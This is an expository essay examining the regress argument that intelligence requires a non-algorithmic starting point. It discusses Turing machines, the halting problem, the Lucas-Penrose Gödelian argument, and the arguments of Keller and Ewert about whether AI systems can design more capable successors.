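# Whether intelligence needs a non-algorithmic starting point: the regress argument and its replies

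## What the question asks and the terms it needs

An algorithm is, roughly, a procedure that a person or a machine can follow step by step without having to think about it. Computers only run algorithms, so anyone who asks whether a machine could become intelligent, or could build a machine more intelligent than itself, has to ask where the algorithms come from. The regress argument starts with a problem that has an algorithmic solution. Something has to find that algorithm, and the finder is either another algorithm or something that is not an algorithm. If it is another algorithm, something has to find that one too. According to the argument, this chain cannot go back forever, so at some point intelligence must have come from outside algorithms.

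There are three possible answers to how much non-algorithmic input intelligence needs. The first is that every real advance needs some, so algorithms left to themselves would eventually fall behind. The second is that only the first step in the chain needs it, and algorithms could do all the designing after that. The third is that no step needs it, including the first.

### What an algorithm is

Before electronic computers existed, logicians wanted to know which questions a person could settle purely by rote, and they called a suitable procedure an "effective method". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) gives four conditions for such a method. The method consists of finitely many exact instructions. Anyone who follows them without error gets the result in finitely many steps. A human being could in principle do the work with only paper and pencil. The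 work requires no insight, intuition or ingenuity.

We can check whether logic alone makes the sentence "it is raining or it is not raining" true by listing the two possible cases (rain, no rain) and working out whether the whole sentence is true in each. It is true in both, so logic alone makes it true. The same method works for any formula that joins basic sentences with "and", "or" and "not". A formula with n basic sentences has 2^n cases, so one with 40 has about a trillion. The method is still effective in the logicians' sense, which doesn't depend on how long it takes.

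The British mathematician Alan Turing replaced this informal notion with an exact one in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936). He described an imaginary machine with a tape of squares, a finite set of symbols and a finite number of internal conditions. The machine reads one square at a time. Its condition and the symbol on that square determine what it does next, which can include printing or erasing a symbol, moving one square left or right, and changing condition. One of Turing's first examples has four conditions. The machine prints 0 and moves right in the first, only moves right in the second, prints 1 and moves right in the third, and moves right and returns to the first condition in the fourth. It therefore prints 0 and 1 in turn on alternate squares forever. More elaborate Turing machines have longer tables of instructions but no new kinds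 of operation. Turing also designed a universal machine, which can do the work of any other Turing machine when that machine's instructions are on its tape. A modern computer treats a program in much the same way.

In everyday argument "algorithm" covers at least three different things:

- a method with a guarantee, which provably does some identifiable job, perhaps within a known margin of error;
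- any process at all that someone can describe, rules of thumb included, whether or not it reliably stops or achieves anything;
- a computable function, meaning a deterministic procedure that always stops and returns an answer.

An argument can easily start with one of these senses of "algorithm" and finish with another. For example, someone might argue that because nobody has a guaranteed method for designing an intelligent machine, there is no algorithm for designing one, so if such a machine appears, something non-algorithmic must have designed it. The premise is about guaranteed methods, but the conclusion is about every procedure a computer could run. A program that shuffles pieces of code, tests the results and keeps whatever works is such a procedure, even though it isn't guaranteed to succeed. It might even find a method that is guaranteed, together with the proof. Whether a piece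 of code counts as a guaranteed method can also depend on who is reading it, since opaque code can join that group, without changing, once somebody works out what it does and why.

The opposite mistake is to infer from "everything that happens is a process one can describe" that "everything that happens is something a computer could do". This doesn't follow, because people can describe machines that no computer could imitate (there is an example below). The worst mistake is to change the meaning of "algorithmic" within a single argument, so that it covers everything an AI system could ever do but excludes whatever people do that doesn't look like rule-following, which settles the question by definition.

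From here on, an algorithm is a procedure that a Turing machine can carry out, whether or not it is guaranteed to work and whether or not anyone understands it. A process is non-algorithmic if no Turing machine could reproduce it, which is a far stronger condition than being human, intuitive, or not yet programmed.

### The Church-Turing thesis

Turing's machine sets the standard because of the Church-Turing thesis, the claim that a Turing machine can calculate anything a person can calculate by an effective method. The American logician Alonzo Church independently reached an equivalent claim, also in 1936, using quite different mathematics.

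The thesis is not a theorem, and Turing admitted that all arguments for it were bound to be "appeals to intuition", but they are good arguments. Every serious attempt to define "effective method" exactly has picked out the same class of functions. This agreement is not conclusive because, as the logician Georg Kreisel objected, all the attempts could share one systematic error. Turing argued more directly that a machine can copy the clerk doing the sum, who takes in only so many squares at a glance, changes one symbol at a time, and has a finite number of relevant states of mind. Kurt Gödel admired this analysis but later objected that a mind is always developing, so its distinguishable states might grow without limit. Logicians accept the thesis despite these objections.

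They accept a claim about rote work. The clerk in Turing's argument uses no insight, because the definition of an effective method forbids it, so the thesis doesn't cover what the clerk could do with insight. Yet people regularly cite it as proof that a computer could simulate a brain, as the philosopher John Searle did in 1992. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that Church's and Turing's arguments don't support any thesis about simulating physical systems. One would need the separate claim that a Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any desired accuracy, which the entry names after the physicists David Deutsch and Stephen Wolfram. Whether this claim is true depends on the laws of physics, and the entry treats it as open. For instance, Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed in 1981 that a wave obeying a standard equation can start from a computable state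 and evolve uncomputably, but nobody knows whether that starting state can occur in nature.

The Church-Turing thesis therefore can't settle the regress dispute for either side. The claim that brains run algorithms needs support from physics or neuroscience. Anyone who denies it has to find a process that violates the Deutsch-Wolfram claim. No one has confirmed such a process in nature, unless physical randomness qualifies.

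### The halting problem

Some tasks are impossible for any algorithm. The standard example is the halting problem, the task of deciding, for any given program, whether it will ever stop. Running the program and waiting doesn't solve it, because a program still running after a year might stop the next day or never stop.

The computer scientist Christopher Strachey heard a proof from Turing in 1953, forgot it, and later published a version a few lines long (Strachey 1965). Suppose someone has written a program T that examines any program and always answers correctly, either "stops" or "does not stop". We can then use T to write a new program, P, which first runs T on P itself. If T answers "stops", P goes into an endless loop, so T is wrong. If T answers "does not stop", P stops at once, so T is wrong again. Since T was supposed to be right about every program, no such T can exist.

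Readers who suspect a trick in P's reference to itself can consult the University of Waterloo's *The Halting Problem*, where the contrary program accepts any program's text as input and the contradiction arises when it receives its own. In *A Mechanical Proof of the Unsolvability of the Halting Problem*, Boyer and Moore (1982) had a computer program verify the argument, after suggesting some of the definitions and intermediate steps. Turing's 1936 proof concerned whether a machine goes on printing digits forever, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the halting problem itself to the logician Martin Davis in the early 1950s, so the usual attribution to Turing is loose. *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (2024) collects many examples of that attribution.

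The theorem rules out a single algorithm that is right about all programs, but it allows a partial halting detector, which decides correctly in many cases and gives no answer in the rest. It also does not make any individual case non-algorithmic. For a given program, either "print yes" or "print no" is an algorithm that gives the right answer, though we may not know which.

Turing made a remark that bears directly on the regress argument. It concerns the endless sequence of digits that records, machine by machine, which ones go on printing for ever. Turing wrote that people can perhaps work out any given number of these digits, but not by a uniform process, and that after enough of them "an essentially new method" becomes necessary. Each new method may itself be an algorithm, so the remark doesn't show that every advance needs outside help. The theorem rules out an algorithm that would supply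 all the correct methods, one after another, until every case had its answer, but the theorem doesn't settle whether intelligence needs all those methods.

### What would count as non-algorithmic

An oracle is an imagined device that answers questions no algorithm can answer, such as whether any given program halts. One design is a Turing machine that keeps speeding up. It takes one moment over its first operation, half a moment over the next, then a quarter, and so on, so it completes infinitely many operations in two moments (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2). To learn whether a program halts, the device writes 0 on an answer square and starts imitating the program. If the program halts, the device goes back and changes the 0 to 1. After two moments, the square shows 1 if the program halts and 0 if it never does. Nobody knows how to build this device, but it can be described clearly, so "describable"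 does not mean the same thing as "algorithmic".

An infinite random sequence would almost certainly count as non-algorithmic too. One can number all possible programs, but Georg Cantor proved in 1874 that one cannot number all the infinite sequences of digits. Most of these sequences therefore have no program that generates them, and a fair coin tossed forever would produce one of them with probability 1. This is true only of infinite sequences, because every finite string has a program that prints it, if only one that contains the string. The blueprint of a thinking machine is a finite string, so some algorithm could have printed it. Saying that a non-algorithmic step produced the blueprint is therefore a claim about its history, that no algorithm did in fact produce it. What a random event could contribute to a chain of designers is a separate question.

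Insight is the hardest candidate to assess. A mathematician may report just seeing that an axiom is true, in a way that no set of rules captures. The report could be sincere even if the process is algorithmic, because people have very little access to how their own brains reach a verdict. To establish that the process is not algorithmic, one would have to show that no Turing machine could match the mathematician's verdicts across an unlimited range of cases, and the fact that nobody has written such a program is no evidence of that.

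### Harmless and vicious regresses

An infinite regress is a series in which each item requires another of the same kind, without end. The regress here comes from two premises. The triggering premise supplies the first item, an algorithm that something found. The repeating premise, which applies to that item and to every item it brings in, is that whatever finds an algorithm is itself an algorithm that something had to find. These two premises alone would allow the series to form a circle, with an algorithm helping to find its own finder, but a finder has to exist before what it finds, so a circle is impossible.

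A regress is not faulty just because it goes on for ever. In arithmetic, every natural number has a successor, zero is not the successor of any number, and no two numbers share a successor. So zero is followed by one, two, three and so on, with no last number. Mathematicians accept this because they never had a reason to think that the numbers run out.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* gives an example of a vicious regress, one that defeats the explanation it belongs to. Anne has no sugar, so she borrows a bag from Breanna, who had borrowed it from Craig, who had borrowed it from Devi, and so on without end. If the chain stopped anywhere, the last lender would be one bag short, and Anne's sugar would have come from that lender. In an endless chain nobody is short, so the borrowing leaves Anne with a bag of sugar that came from nowhere.

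A regress may instead defeat a particular explanation. The philosopher Ricki Bliss points out that each loan in the chain is explained by the loan before it, but the chain doesn't explain why there is any sugar in it at all. Whether the regress is vicious depends on which of these someone set out to explain. Similarly, "an earlier algorithm found it" explains where a particular algorithm came from, however long the chain is, but even an endless chain doesn't explain how there came to be any algorithms.

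The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Infinite Regress Arguments* leave open whether all vicious regresses fail for the same reason. An endless chain of finders has a more concrete problem than the sugar example, because finding something takes time. The best evidence suggests that the past is finite, and there is some reason to think that every change takes at least a certain minimum time, which would prevent infinitely many discoveries from fitting into a finite past. All three answers can therefore accept that the chain had a beginning. They can't assume that the beginning was non-algorithmic, because stopping the regress requires only that no earlier algorithm found the first one.

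## The view that every advance needs something non-algorithmic

The regress argument appears in its simplest form in *AI is not enough*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum whose members write a lot about AI. The post's author wanted to show that AI can't keep increasing its own intelligence without help from outside. The post's argument adds two steps, 4 and 5 below, to the regress:

1. What finds an algorithm is either an earlier algorithm or something non-algorithmic.
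2. An AI system has only algorithms to work with, so it needs an earlier algorithm each time.
3. This series can't go back forever, so it must start with something non-algorithmic.
4. However good a seed AI is (a first AI system meant to improve itself or design better successors), a better one always remains to be found, and no algorithm can find it.
5. Further growth in general intelligence therefore always relies on something non-algorithmic.

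The author doesn't deny that intelligence could grow very fast, but expects fast growth to come from human intuition, machine precision and the order of nature acting together. On this view, even a seed AI that had improved itself 100,000 times would lose its lead once somebody found a better seed AI.

Steps 1 to 3 are about how a chain of algorithms begins, so the conclusion about every later stage depends on step 4. Here the author says that no *known* algorithm could find the better seed AI, and soon afterwards that no algorithm could. The second claim does not follow from the first, because an algorithm that nobody has written yet might find the better seed AI, and the existing seed AI might write that algorithm. One commenter added that a single non-algorithmic step at the start would stop the regress, in which case no later stage would need another.

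Later in the discussion, the author conceded that the argument fails if the universe itself runs on an algorithm that was simply there from the start, because everything else, including arithmetic, could then follow from it. The author rejected this picture, arguing that the laws of nature are not arbitrary, that they have a deeper order no algorithm could have produced, and that we have no reason to think this order has ceased to operate. That would explain why non-algorithmic help continues. But it is a belief about where physical laws come from, and the regress argument does not support it. The author acknowledged this, calling the disagreement one of worldview.

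Another commenter argued that if people solve problems by non-algorithmic means, they must have got those means from somewhere. That series can't go back forever either, so by the same reasoning it must have begun with something algorithmic. The author replied that it could have begun with an undetermined event, which quantum mechanics seems to allow. But the author had already dismissed as ridiculous the idea that the first algorithm appeared at random. If an undetermined event could start the non-algorithmic series, it is hard to see why one couldn't also start the series of algorithms.

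### The axioms of arithmetic

The author's main example of something no algorithm could find is the axioms of arithmetic, the statements from which proofs about whole numbers start. Two of them are that zero is a natural number and that every natural number has a successor. According to the author, nobody can derive these from anything weaker, and people accept them because they simply see that they make sense. The author argues that a computer can only work out the consequences of axioms it already has, so an AI could never have invented the natural numbers.

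Every proof has to start somewhere, but discovering an axiom is different from deriving it inside a system. Giuseppe Peano published his axioms for arithmetic in 1889 without having proved them from simpler ones. Presumably he looked at how people count and calculate, tried various formulations, and kept the ones that gave the right results. We can't tell from the finished axioms whether that search was algorithmic. As another commenter noticed, the example relies on both discovery and derivation to conclude that people are not algorithmic, since people invented arithmetic but nobody can derive it from a simpler system. People didn't derive it that way either, so the example doesn't distinguish them from machines.

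One commenter described formalising the numbers by repeatedly asking the sort of question the mathematician George Pólya recommended in *How to Solve It*, such as whether there is a simpler version of the problem to start with. The author called this a nice metaphor but not an algorithm in the computer scientist's sense. That objection is fair, since the commenter's procedure included a "black box" for deciding whether the result was any good. But the objection gives no reason to think that the box's contents are non-algorithmic.

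The author also argued more generally that programs follow fixed rules and so can't go beyond them. The best reply in the discussion compares this to how computers add large numbers. A 32-bit processor can handle whole numbers only up to 4,294,967,295 in a single operation, but a program can add larger ones by splitting them into pieces, adding the pieces and carrying, much as a child who knows only single-digit sums can add long numbers. Similarly, a program whose own rules never change can write down new rules, try them out and start using them. The author objected that such rules would just be derived from the old ones. The old rules would certainly *cause* the new ones, but they needn't imply them. For example, a program can print a statement and then its opposite, though no consistent set of axioms implies both.

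In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) gives a biological version of the idea that algorithms stay within what someone has given them. Living things build and maintain themselves, so they have their own goal of staying alive. An algorithm's objective, data and computing environment all ultimately come from people, and Jaeger argues that it can't go beyond the limits these set. Even if he is right about where objectives come from, it doesn't follow that the people who supply them do anything a Turing machine couldn't reproduce. It also doesn't follow that people must keep helping, because a program whose objective is to design better programs might be able to pursue it alone.

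Another commenter accused the post's author of the shift in meaning described earlier, using "algorithm" broadly for machines and narrowly for people. One of the author's examples was making tea, which people do without a precise step-by-step method. A robot that made tea just as loosely would still be running an algorithm. To distinguish the person from the robot, the author would need evidence that no Turing machine could reproduce what the person does. The author didn't claim to have any and doubted that such things can be known.

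### The Gödelian argument of Lucas and Penrose

The best-known academic argument that minds are not algorithmic starts from a theorem about formal systems. A formal system is a set of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving theorems from them, and it is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its denial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* states that any consistent formal system containing enough arithmetic can neither prove nor disprove some statements in its own language, and can't prove its own consistency. For the first result, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence that amounts to "this sentence is not provable in this system". If the system proved the sentence, it would have proved something false. A consistent system therefore doesn't prove it, and since that is what the sentence asserts, the sentence is true.

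Lucas (1961) argued in *Minds, Machines and Goedel* that minds are not machines. A machine has a finite number of kinds of operation and starting assumptions, so we can write them down as the rules and axioms of a formal system. The arithmetical statements that the machine can produce as true are the theorems of that system. If the machine is consistent, it can't produce the system's Gödel sentence, but a person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the sentence is true.

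An obvious answer is to give the machine the missing sentence as an extra axiom, but this makes it a different machine with a different Gödel sentence. One can also program the machine to add each new Gödel sentence automatically. Lucas replied that a finite rule must generate this infinite list, and that a person who takes the rule into account can find another sentence that the machine cannot prove. He compared the dispute to a game in which his opponent has to move first by specifying a machine, and Lucas then looks for its Gödel sentence. Turing had already objected that each win defeats only one machine, and that another machine might answer correctly. Lucas accepted this but thought it irrelevant, because anyone who thinks the mind is a machine has to think it is one particular machine.

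The standard reply is that Gödel's reasoning establishes only that if the system is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true. The machine can prove this conditional too. To beat the machine, Lucas has to assert the Gödel sentence itself, so he has to know that the system is consistent. When the system is supposed to be a model of Lucas, he has to know that he is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, such a system can't prove its own consistency if it is consistent. Perhaps people are consistent machines that can't establish their own consistency, or perhaps they are inconsistent machines. Hartley Rogers and Hilary Putnam had raised these possibilities before Lucas published.

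Lucas replied that people contradict themselves by mistake and withdraw one of the two statements when they notice. He added that in ordinary logic everything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent machine would assert anything, which people don't do. He also argued that we must assume we are consistent in order to think at all. These are good reasons to believe that people are mostly consistent, but a machine that reviewed its own record could reach the same conclusion about itself for similar reasons. Lucas also admitted that naive set theory had seemed a natural part of common sense but turned out to be inconsistent. He could say only that people would remove any further inconsistency they found, which does not show that they know there is none.

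The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* describes two other objections. Paul Benacerraf pointed out in 1967 that constructing a system's Gödel sentence requires a good understanding of the system, and the system that describes a human mind may be too complicated for any human to understand. C. H. Whiteley gave a counterexample in 1962, the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Lucas can't assert it without contradicting himself, so it is true, and anybody else can say so. This doesn't mean that everybody else has a power of insight that Lucas lacks, because a statement about a particular speaker can be harder for that speaker to assert.

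The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and gave a new version in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). As Penrose (1996) restates it, a mathematician considers a formal system F that might capture every method of proof open to human beings. She reasons that if she is F, then F must be sound, meaning that it proves only true statements. F′, which is F with the added assumption "I am F", must then be sound too, so its Gödel sentence is true and F′ can't prove it. But she has just established that this sentence is true by assuming that she is F, and F′ should be able to prove whatever she can on that assumption. This is a contradiction, so she is not F. Since F could be any formal system presented to her, Penrose concludes that none captures human mathematical reasoning.

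Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, thought this much more interesting than the earlier argument. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he objected to the assumption that we know ourselves to be sound, and tried to show that this assumption alone leads to a contradiction. Penrose replied that the contradiction disappears if we consider only statements that some given Turing machine never halts. He described a system that asserts exactly the true statements of this kind and can consistently trust itself. The example shows that trusting oneself needn't be contradictory, but the system is an oracle, as Penrose says, and the example gives us no reason to think that mathematicians are equally reliable. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and it stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood refuted it. Penrose distinguishes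 such correctable mistakes from truths that mathematicians find "unassailable", but the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who used Kempe's proof as an example, found this distinction far too vague.

Gödel concluded from his theorems only that either an idealised human mind can prove more mathematics than any machine, or there are mathematical truths that even such a mind can't prove. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, lays down axioms for truth, for what a machine can prove and for what an idealised mind can prove, and Gödel's claim follows from them. But results by the logicians Reinhardt and Carlson show that these axioms aren't enough to prove that the mind can outdo every machine. The axioms seem to include everything assumed in Lucas's argument and Penrose's early one, so a cleverer argument from the same assumptions won't prove it either.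 Koellner discusses Penrose's later argument in a companion paper.

The argument still has defenders. *Implications of Tarski's Undefinability Theorem on the Theory of Everything* (2024), a physics paper, claims that human thought is either non-algorithmic or inconsistent. This leaves out the possibility, which the standard reply relies on, that human thought is algorithmic and consistent but people can't prove its consistency.

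Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, attacks the argument in a new way, by showing that a formal system can, in one sense, prove its own consistency. For David Hilbert, consistency meant that no actual, finite derivation ends in a contradiction such as 0 = 1. Artemov gives a procedure that takes any derivation in standard arithmetic and constructs a proof, in the same system, that it doesn't end in 0 = 1. He also proves within that system that the procedure always works. He says that this dismantles the Lucas-Penrose argument. It does undermine Lucas's claim that a consistent machine can't conclude that it is consistent. However, arithmetic still can't prove the single formula with which Gödel expressed consistency, so Lucas could point to that formula as a sentence the machine doesn't produce. He would still have to explain how a person knows that it is true.

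Even if the Gödelian argument worked, it wouldn't show that every advance needs something non-algorithmic. Lucas said the dispute was about how minds operate, not how they come into being. He accepted that machines might outdo people in nearly all respects, and he called the question they can't answer "a rather niggling, even trivial, question". A series of programs could get steadily better at medicine, engineering and most of mathematics, and at designing their own successors, without any of them proving its own Gödel sentence.

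### Keller's argument about automatic programmers

Andreas Keller, an independent philosopher and computer programmer in Hannover, makes an argument that applies more directly to AI systems that design other systems. It appears in the June 2026 instalment of Against Professional Philosophy's *Creativistic Philosophy*, a series of online essays. The argument concerns computable total functions, each of which has a program that takes any natural number, always stops, and returns a natural number. Since texts, pictures and other data can be coded as numbers, these functions can represent all programs that always finish.

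No algorithm can list all the computable total functions and nothing else. Suppose an algorithm lists some of them as f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on. We can then define a new function:

d(n) = fₙ(n) + 1

To calculate d(5), for example, we take the fifth function on the list, apply it to 5, and add 1. This always gives an answer, so d is a computable total function too. But d can't be on the list. If it were number m, then d(m) would equal fₘ(m), but by definition it equals fₘ(m) + 1.

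Keller works through a simple case in the May instalment of *Creativistic Philosophy* (2026). The list contains only constant functions. The first always returns 1, the second always returns 2, and so on. The recipe produces a function that returns 2 for the input 1, 3 for the input 2, and 4 for the input 3, which no constant function does. We can add this function to the list, but the longer list will be missing another.

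We can, however, easily list all the *programs* in a programming language. One program generates every possible string of symbols, and another discards the strings that break the rules of the language. If a third program could discard those that fail to halt for some input, the remaining programs would give us the impossible list, so no such program exists. Keller concludes that an automatic programmer, meaning a system that writes programs to match a specification, can't be both complete and error-free. It must either deliver nothing for some specifications or deliver some faulty programs. Someone can fix any particular gap or fault, but Keller says that no algorithm can fix all of them on its own, "unlike creative humans".

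He is right about the algorithms. But the result rules out a perfect automatic programmer, not one that keeps getting better, and it doesn't put any particular computable function out of reach. In the November 2025 instalment of *Creativistic Philosophy*, Keller notes that the complete list of programs must include the ones we are looking for. But no algorithm can pick out all of them without letting others through.

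The comparison with people needs a separate argument. In the November instalment, Keller claims that an algorithm can't produce a reference to itself as a whole. If it could, he argues, it could find the function missing from its own list and add it, so somebody outside the algorithm has to add the function. He says mathematicians and programmers "seem" able to step outside any formal description of their work. In the December 2025 instalment of *Creativistic Philosophy* (2025), he calls this the Creativity Hypothesis and says he will assume it for the rest of the series. His contrast between machines and "creative humans" in June 2026 therefore applies a hypothesis he adopted six months earlier.

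The claim about self-reference is doubtful. Programs can refer to themselves as a whole, as the program P in Strachey's proof does when it runs the supposed halting detector on itself. A program could keep adding the missing function to its list. It would never finish, because the whole process of listing and adding is itself an algorithm, with a missing function of its own. But nobody has shown that a person who kept adding functions would do any better. The helper outside the algorithm can also be an algorithm, because the recipe for d is mechanical and a second program can apply it to the first.

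Keller offers some evidence for the hypothesis. He argues that if people had the same limits as algorithms, some computable patterns would be permanently beyond human understanding. But perhaps some are, and we wouldn't necessarily notice. He also points out that human knowledge keeps developing, and he connects this with writing, printing and computers, which gave each culture more room to store new patterns. But more storage and new information from outside would help a program as well. His other evidence is that nobody has managed to turn the humanities and social sciences into exact sciences. But we would expect that just as much if human thought were algorithmic and extremely complicated as if it were non-algorithmic.

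*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) uses reasoning related to Gödel's and Turing's to prove limits of this kind on AI systems, but it states explicitly that it doesn't aim to show a separation between AI and human reasoning. To show one here, Keller would need evidence that people can decide, for every program and without mistakes, whether it always halts. Human programmers give up on some tasks and make mistakes in others, the same two failings he proves for machines.

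## The view that only the origin has to be non-algorithmic

One commenter on *AI is not enough* accepted, for the sake of argument, that algorithms must ultimately come from something non-algorithmic. The commenter supposed that the "Finger of God" once implants intelligence into a computer, a human being or anything else. The recipient can then design something more intelligent than itself, which can do the same, and so on. Because the chain has a beginning that no algorithm produced, there is no infinite regress, and every later step can be algorithmic.

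The commenter didn't think any such event had happened, and wrote in the same comment that, so far as we know, everything people come up with is the product of algorithms. The commenter used the Finger of God only to grant the post's disputed premise and see whether the conclusion follows from it.

### Why one step stops the regress

Imagine ten programs, each of which wrote the next. The seventh came from the sixth, which came from the fifth, and so on back to the first, which no program wrote. Tracing the tenth back takes more steps but ends at the same program. Adding a thousand more programs wouldn't create a need for a second starting point. Similarly, someone lighting a row of candles needs a match only for the first, and can light each of the others from the one before it.

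So the regress supports at most the claim that *some* algorithm had a non-algorithmic source, not the author's conclusion that *every* increase in general intelligence needs one.

The same mistake came up later in the discussion, when the author argued that an algorithm can't be the ultimate selector of other algorithms, because something would have to select that algorithm, and so on without end. A commenter answered that this regress has only one step. For example, a person might choose a program that tries thousands of sorting methods and keeps the fastest. The person makes one choice, and the program makes all the others without anyone having to choose it again.

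Another commenter pointed out that in practice the series soon reaches a person, who tries a few methods and stops when one is good enough. Nobody designed people to choose algorithms, so the series of designed selectors ends there. But the commenter added that this doesn't show whether an algorithm could choose as well as a person does. The regress can stop at a person even if that person is algorithmic.

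The commenter who proposed the Finger of God was also willing to suppose that there will always be some better AI that no algorithm can find. A superintelligent AI would be just as useful or dangerous even if some special process could create a better one. So even if algorithms can't find every improvement, they might still find enough to go far beyond human ability.

However, in the one-step reply, the commenter also assumed that an intelligent thing can design a more intelligent one. Lighting candles from one another explains why they are all burning, but gives no reason to expect each flame to be brighter than the last. The regress argument gives no reason to doubt the commenter's assumption, but stopping the regress doesn't prove it either.

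### The post author's answers

The author first responded that the commenter had merely asserted that everything is algorithmic. The commenter did believe something like that, but the one-step reply doesn't depend on that belief, since it starts from the opposite assumption. The author also called it ridiculous to say that God created the first algorithm. This objection is strange, because the author's own argument needs a non-algorithmic source for the first algorithm. "The Finger of God" is just a name for that source, and the reply works equally well with a source the author finds more believable.

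Later the author gave a reason why one step might not be enough. Unless people happen to find the best possible seed AI, there will be a better one, and finding it may require a totally new algorithm. According to the author, the existing seed AI can't start again from nothing because it would have to delete itself. The author imagined a good seed AI asking people to rewrite a part of its code that it couldn't change without destroying itself. People can make a fresh start because, even if they run on an algorithm, they don't know which one.

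But a program doesn't have to overwrite itself to produce a different program. It can write the new one to a separate file, run it, compare the results with its own, and let the new program take over if it does better. The two programs needn't share any code. It is also unclear why not knowing one's own algorithm should help. If it does, we can give a program the same advantage by denying it access to its own code.

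The author's main answer was that the order behind the laws of nature should still be active. Another commenter had noticed that the regress argument resembles the old argument that God must exist because there has to be an uncaused cause. The author didn't mind the comparison, and accepted "God" as a name for the mysterious source of all order, but not for a separate being. The author wrote that God in this sense is both the uncaused cause and everything caused. If the source of order is in everything, it can hardly have acted once and then withdrawn, so it makes sense that the author expected it to still be active.

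This is a new premise, because a source that acted once and then disappeared would also stop the regress. The author's conclusion also requires the order to help people find better seed AIs without helping programs do the same. The author admitted that the known laws of nature are mostly algorithmic, apart from quantum indeterminacy, and that brains can't depart from them very far or we would have noticed. The author thought that a small departure might still be crucial, but offered no evidence of one. And if the order pervades all of nature, it is present in computers too, so the author would have to explain why it helps neurons but not transistors.

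The author also wrote that this order can always yield more powerful seed AIs, since no single algorithm is the most powerful. But that wouldn't prevent algorithms from producing ever more powerful ones indefinitely. Similarly, there is no largest whole number, yet a simple program can keep producing larger ones by adding 1.

At one point the author came close to accepting the one-step view, conceding that an algorithm could in theory be behind everything people do. But the author held that something non-algorithmic would still have had to arrive at that algorithm, which "just shifts the mystery from humans to something else". The computer scientist Winston Ewert has argued for a very similar position.

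### Ewert's argument for a non-algorithmic origin

Ewert makes his argument in "The Human Mind's Sophisticated Algorithm and Its Implications", a chapter in *Minding the Brain* (2023). The publisher is the Discovery Institute, an American organisation that promotes intelligent design, the view that an intelligent cause explains living things better than unguided evolution does. According to *More Than Matter*, a review in Salvo by one of the publisher's editors, the book's contributors all reject the idea that people are purely physical but disagree about most other things. In a Mind Matters interview, *Dr. Winston Ewert* (2025), Ewert said he probably differs from many of them in treating human problem-solving as algorithmic.

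His argument has five steps:

1. Human problem-solving is an algorithm, though a very sophisticated one.
2. We can restate any problem as a question about whether some program halts, so anything that solves problems is a partial halting detector.
3. A partial halting detector can come only from a more powerful halting detector.
4. The human mind therefore came from something more powerful than itself. If that was an algorithm too, it came from something more powerful still.
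5. This series can't go back forever, so it began with an intelligence that is not an algorithm.

In step 1, Ewert is concerned only with the ability to answer questions, such as what two plus two is, whether an argument is valid, or whether the sun is likely to rise tomorrow. He leaves out consciousness, meaning what it is like to feel cold or taste chocolate. He doesn't think computation alone could produce consciousness, any more than the quadratic formula could be conscious.

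He thinks this ability is algorithmic mainly because it has limits. People can tell whether some programs halt but not others, and the same is true of every algorithm. His example is the busy beaver problem, which asks for the largest number that a program of a given length can describe. People have found the answer for some very short programs, but they get stuck on longer ones because there are too many programs to examine. As Ewert says, we would expect this if they were reaching the limits of an algorithm, but a non-algorithmic mind with limited time and memory could get stuck in the same place. He presents the argument as an intuition that makes him sympathetic to the algorithmic view, and it doesn't support anything stronger.

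He has a better point against people who reject the algorithmic view because mathematicians are so much better than programs at finding proofs. They are comparing mathematicians with existing programs, but the question is whether people can do more than *any possible* program. One can always improve a partial halting detector by adding another pattern of programs that halt or never halt.

Ewert illustrates step 2 with the Goldbach conjecture, which states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes (for example, 88 is 17 plus 71). Nobody had proved the conjecture when he gave the interview. We can write a program that checks 4, 6, 8 and so on, and stops if it finds a number that is not the sum of two primes. The program runs forever if and only if the conjecture is true, so anyone who could tell whether it halts would know whether the conjecture is true. Similarly, to find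 out whether a conclusion follows from some premises, we can write a program that tries every possible proof and stops when it finds one that works.

Restating a problem as a halting question is harder outside mathematics. To do this for the question about tomorrow's sunrise, we would first need an exact rule for calculating the probability from past sunrises. A program could then apply the rule and halt if the probability was above, say, 99%. But much of the intelligence involved in such questions lies in choosing a sensible rule. Ewert could reply that choosing the rule is another problem to restate, but somebody would have to say exactly what counts as a good choice.

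### The premise that carries the argument

Step 3 distinguishes Ewert's argument from the post's. In August 2026, ID the Future, another Discovery Institute podcast, rebroadcast the 2025 Mind Matters interviews as *Why AI and Darwinian Theory Share the Same Computational Limits*. Ewert says there that the "linchpin" of his argument is the idea that an algorithm can construct only algorithms less sophisticated than itself.

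He starts from the problem of checking a halting detector. Suppose detector A has to determine whether detector B is reliable. We can write a program that searches all other programs for one that B gets wrong. If B classifies a program as never stopping but it does stop, running it for long enough will expose the mistake. The search halts if it finds a mistake and otherwise goes on forever. To determine whether B is reliable, A therefore has to answer another halting question, much like the one about Goldbach's conjecture.

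Ewert argues that a detector can't confirm its own correctness or that of a more powerful detector. He appeals to the standard proof about the halting problem, which uses a contrary program that does the opposite of whatever the detector predicts. A detector can avoid the contradiction by not judging itself. Ewert concludes that a detector can confirm the correctness only of less powerful detectors.

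He then argues that to build a more sophisticated intelligence, you need to know that whatever you add is correct. You can only know this if you can evaluate the addition, and in that case you were already that intelligent. He would have to give the same answer to his own remark that one can always improve a halting detector by adding another pattern, since somebody has to know that the pattern is right.

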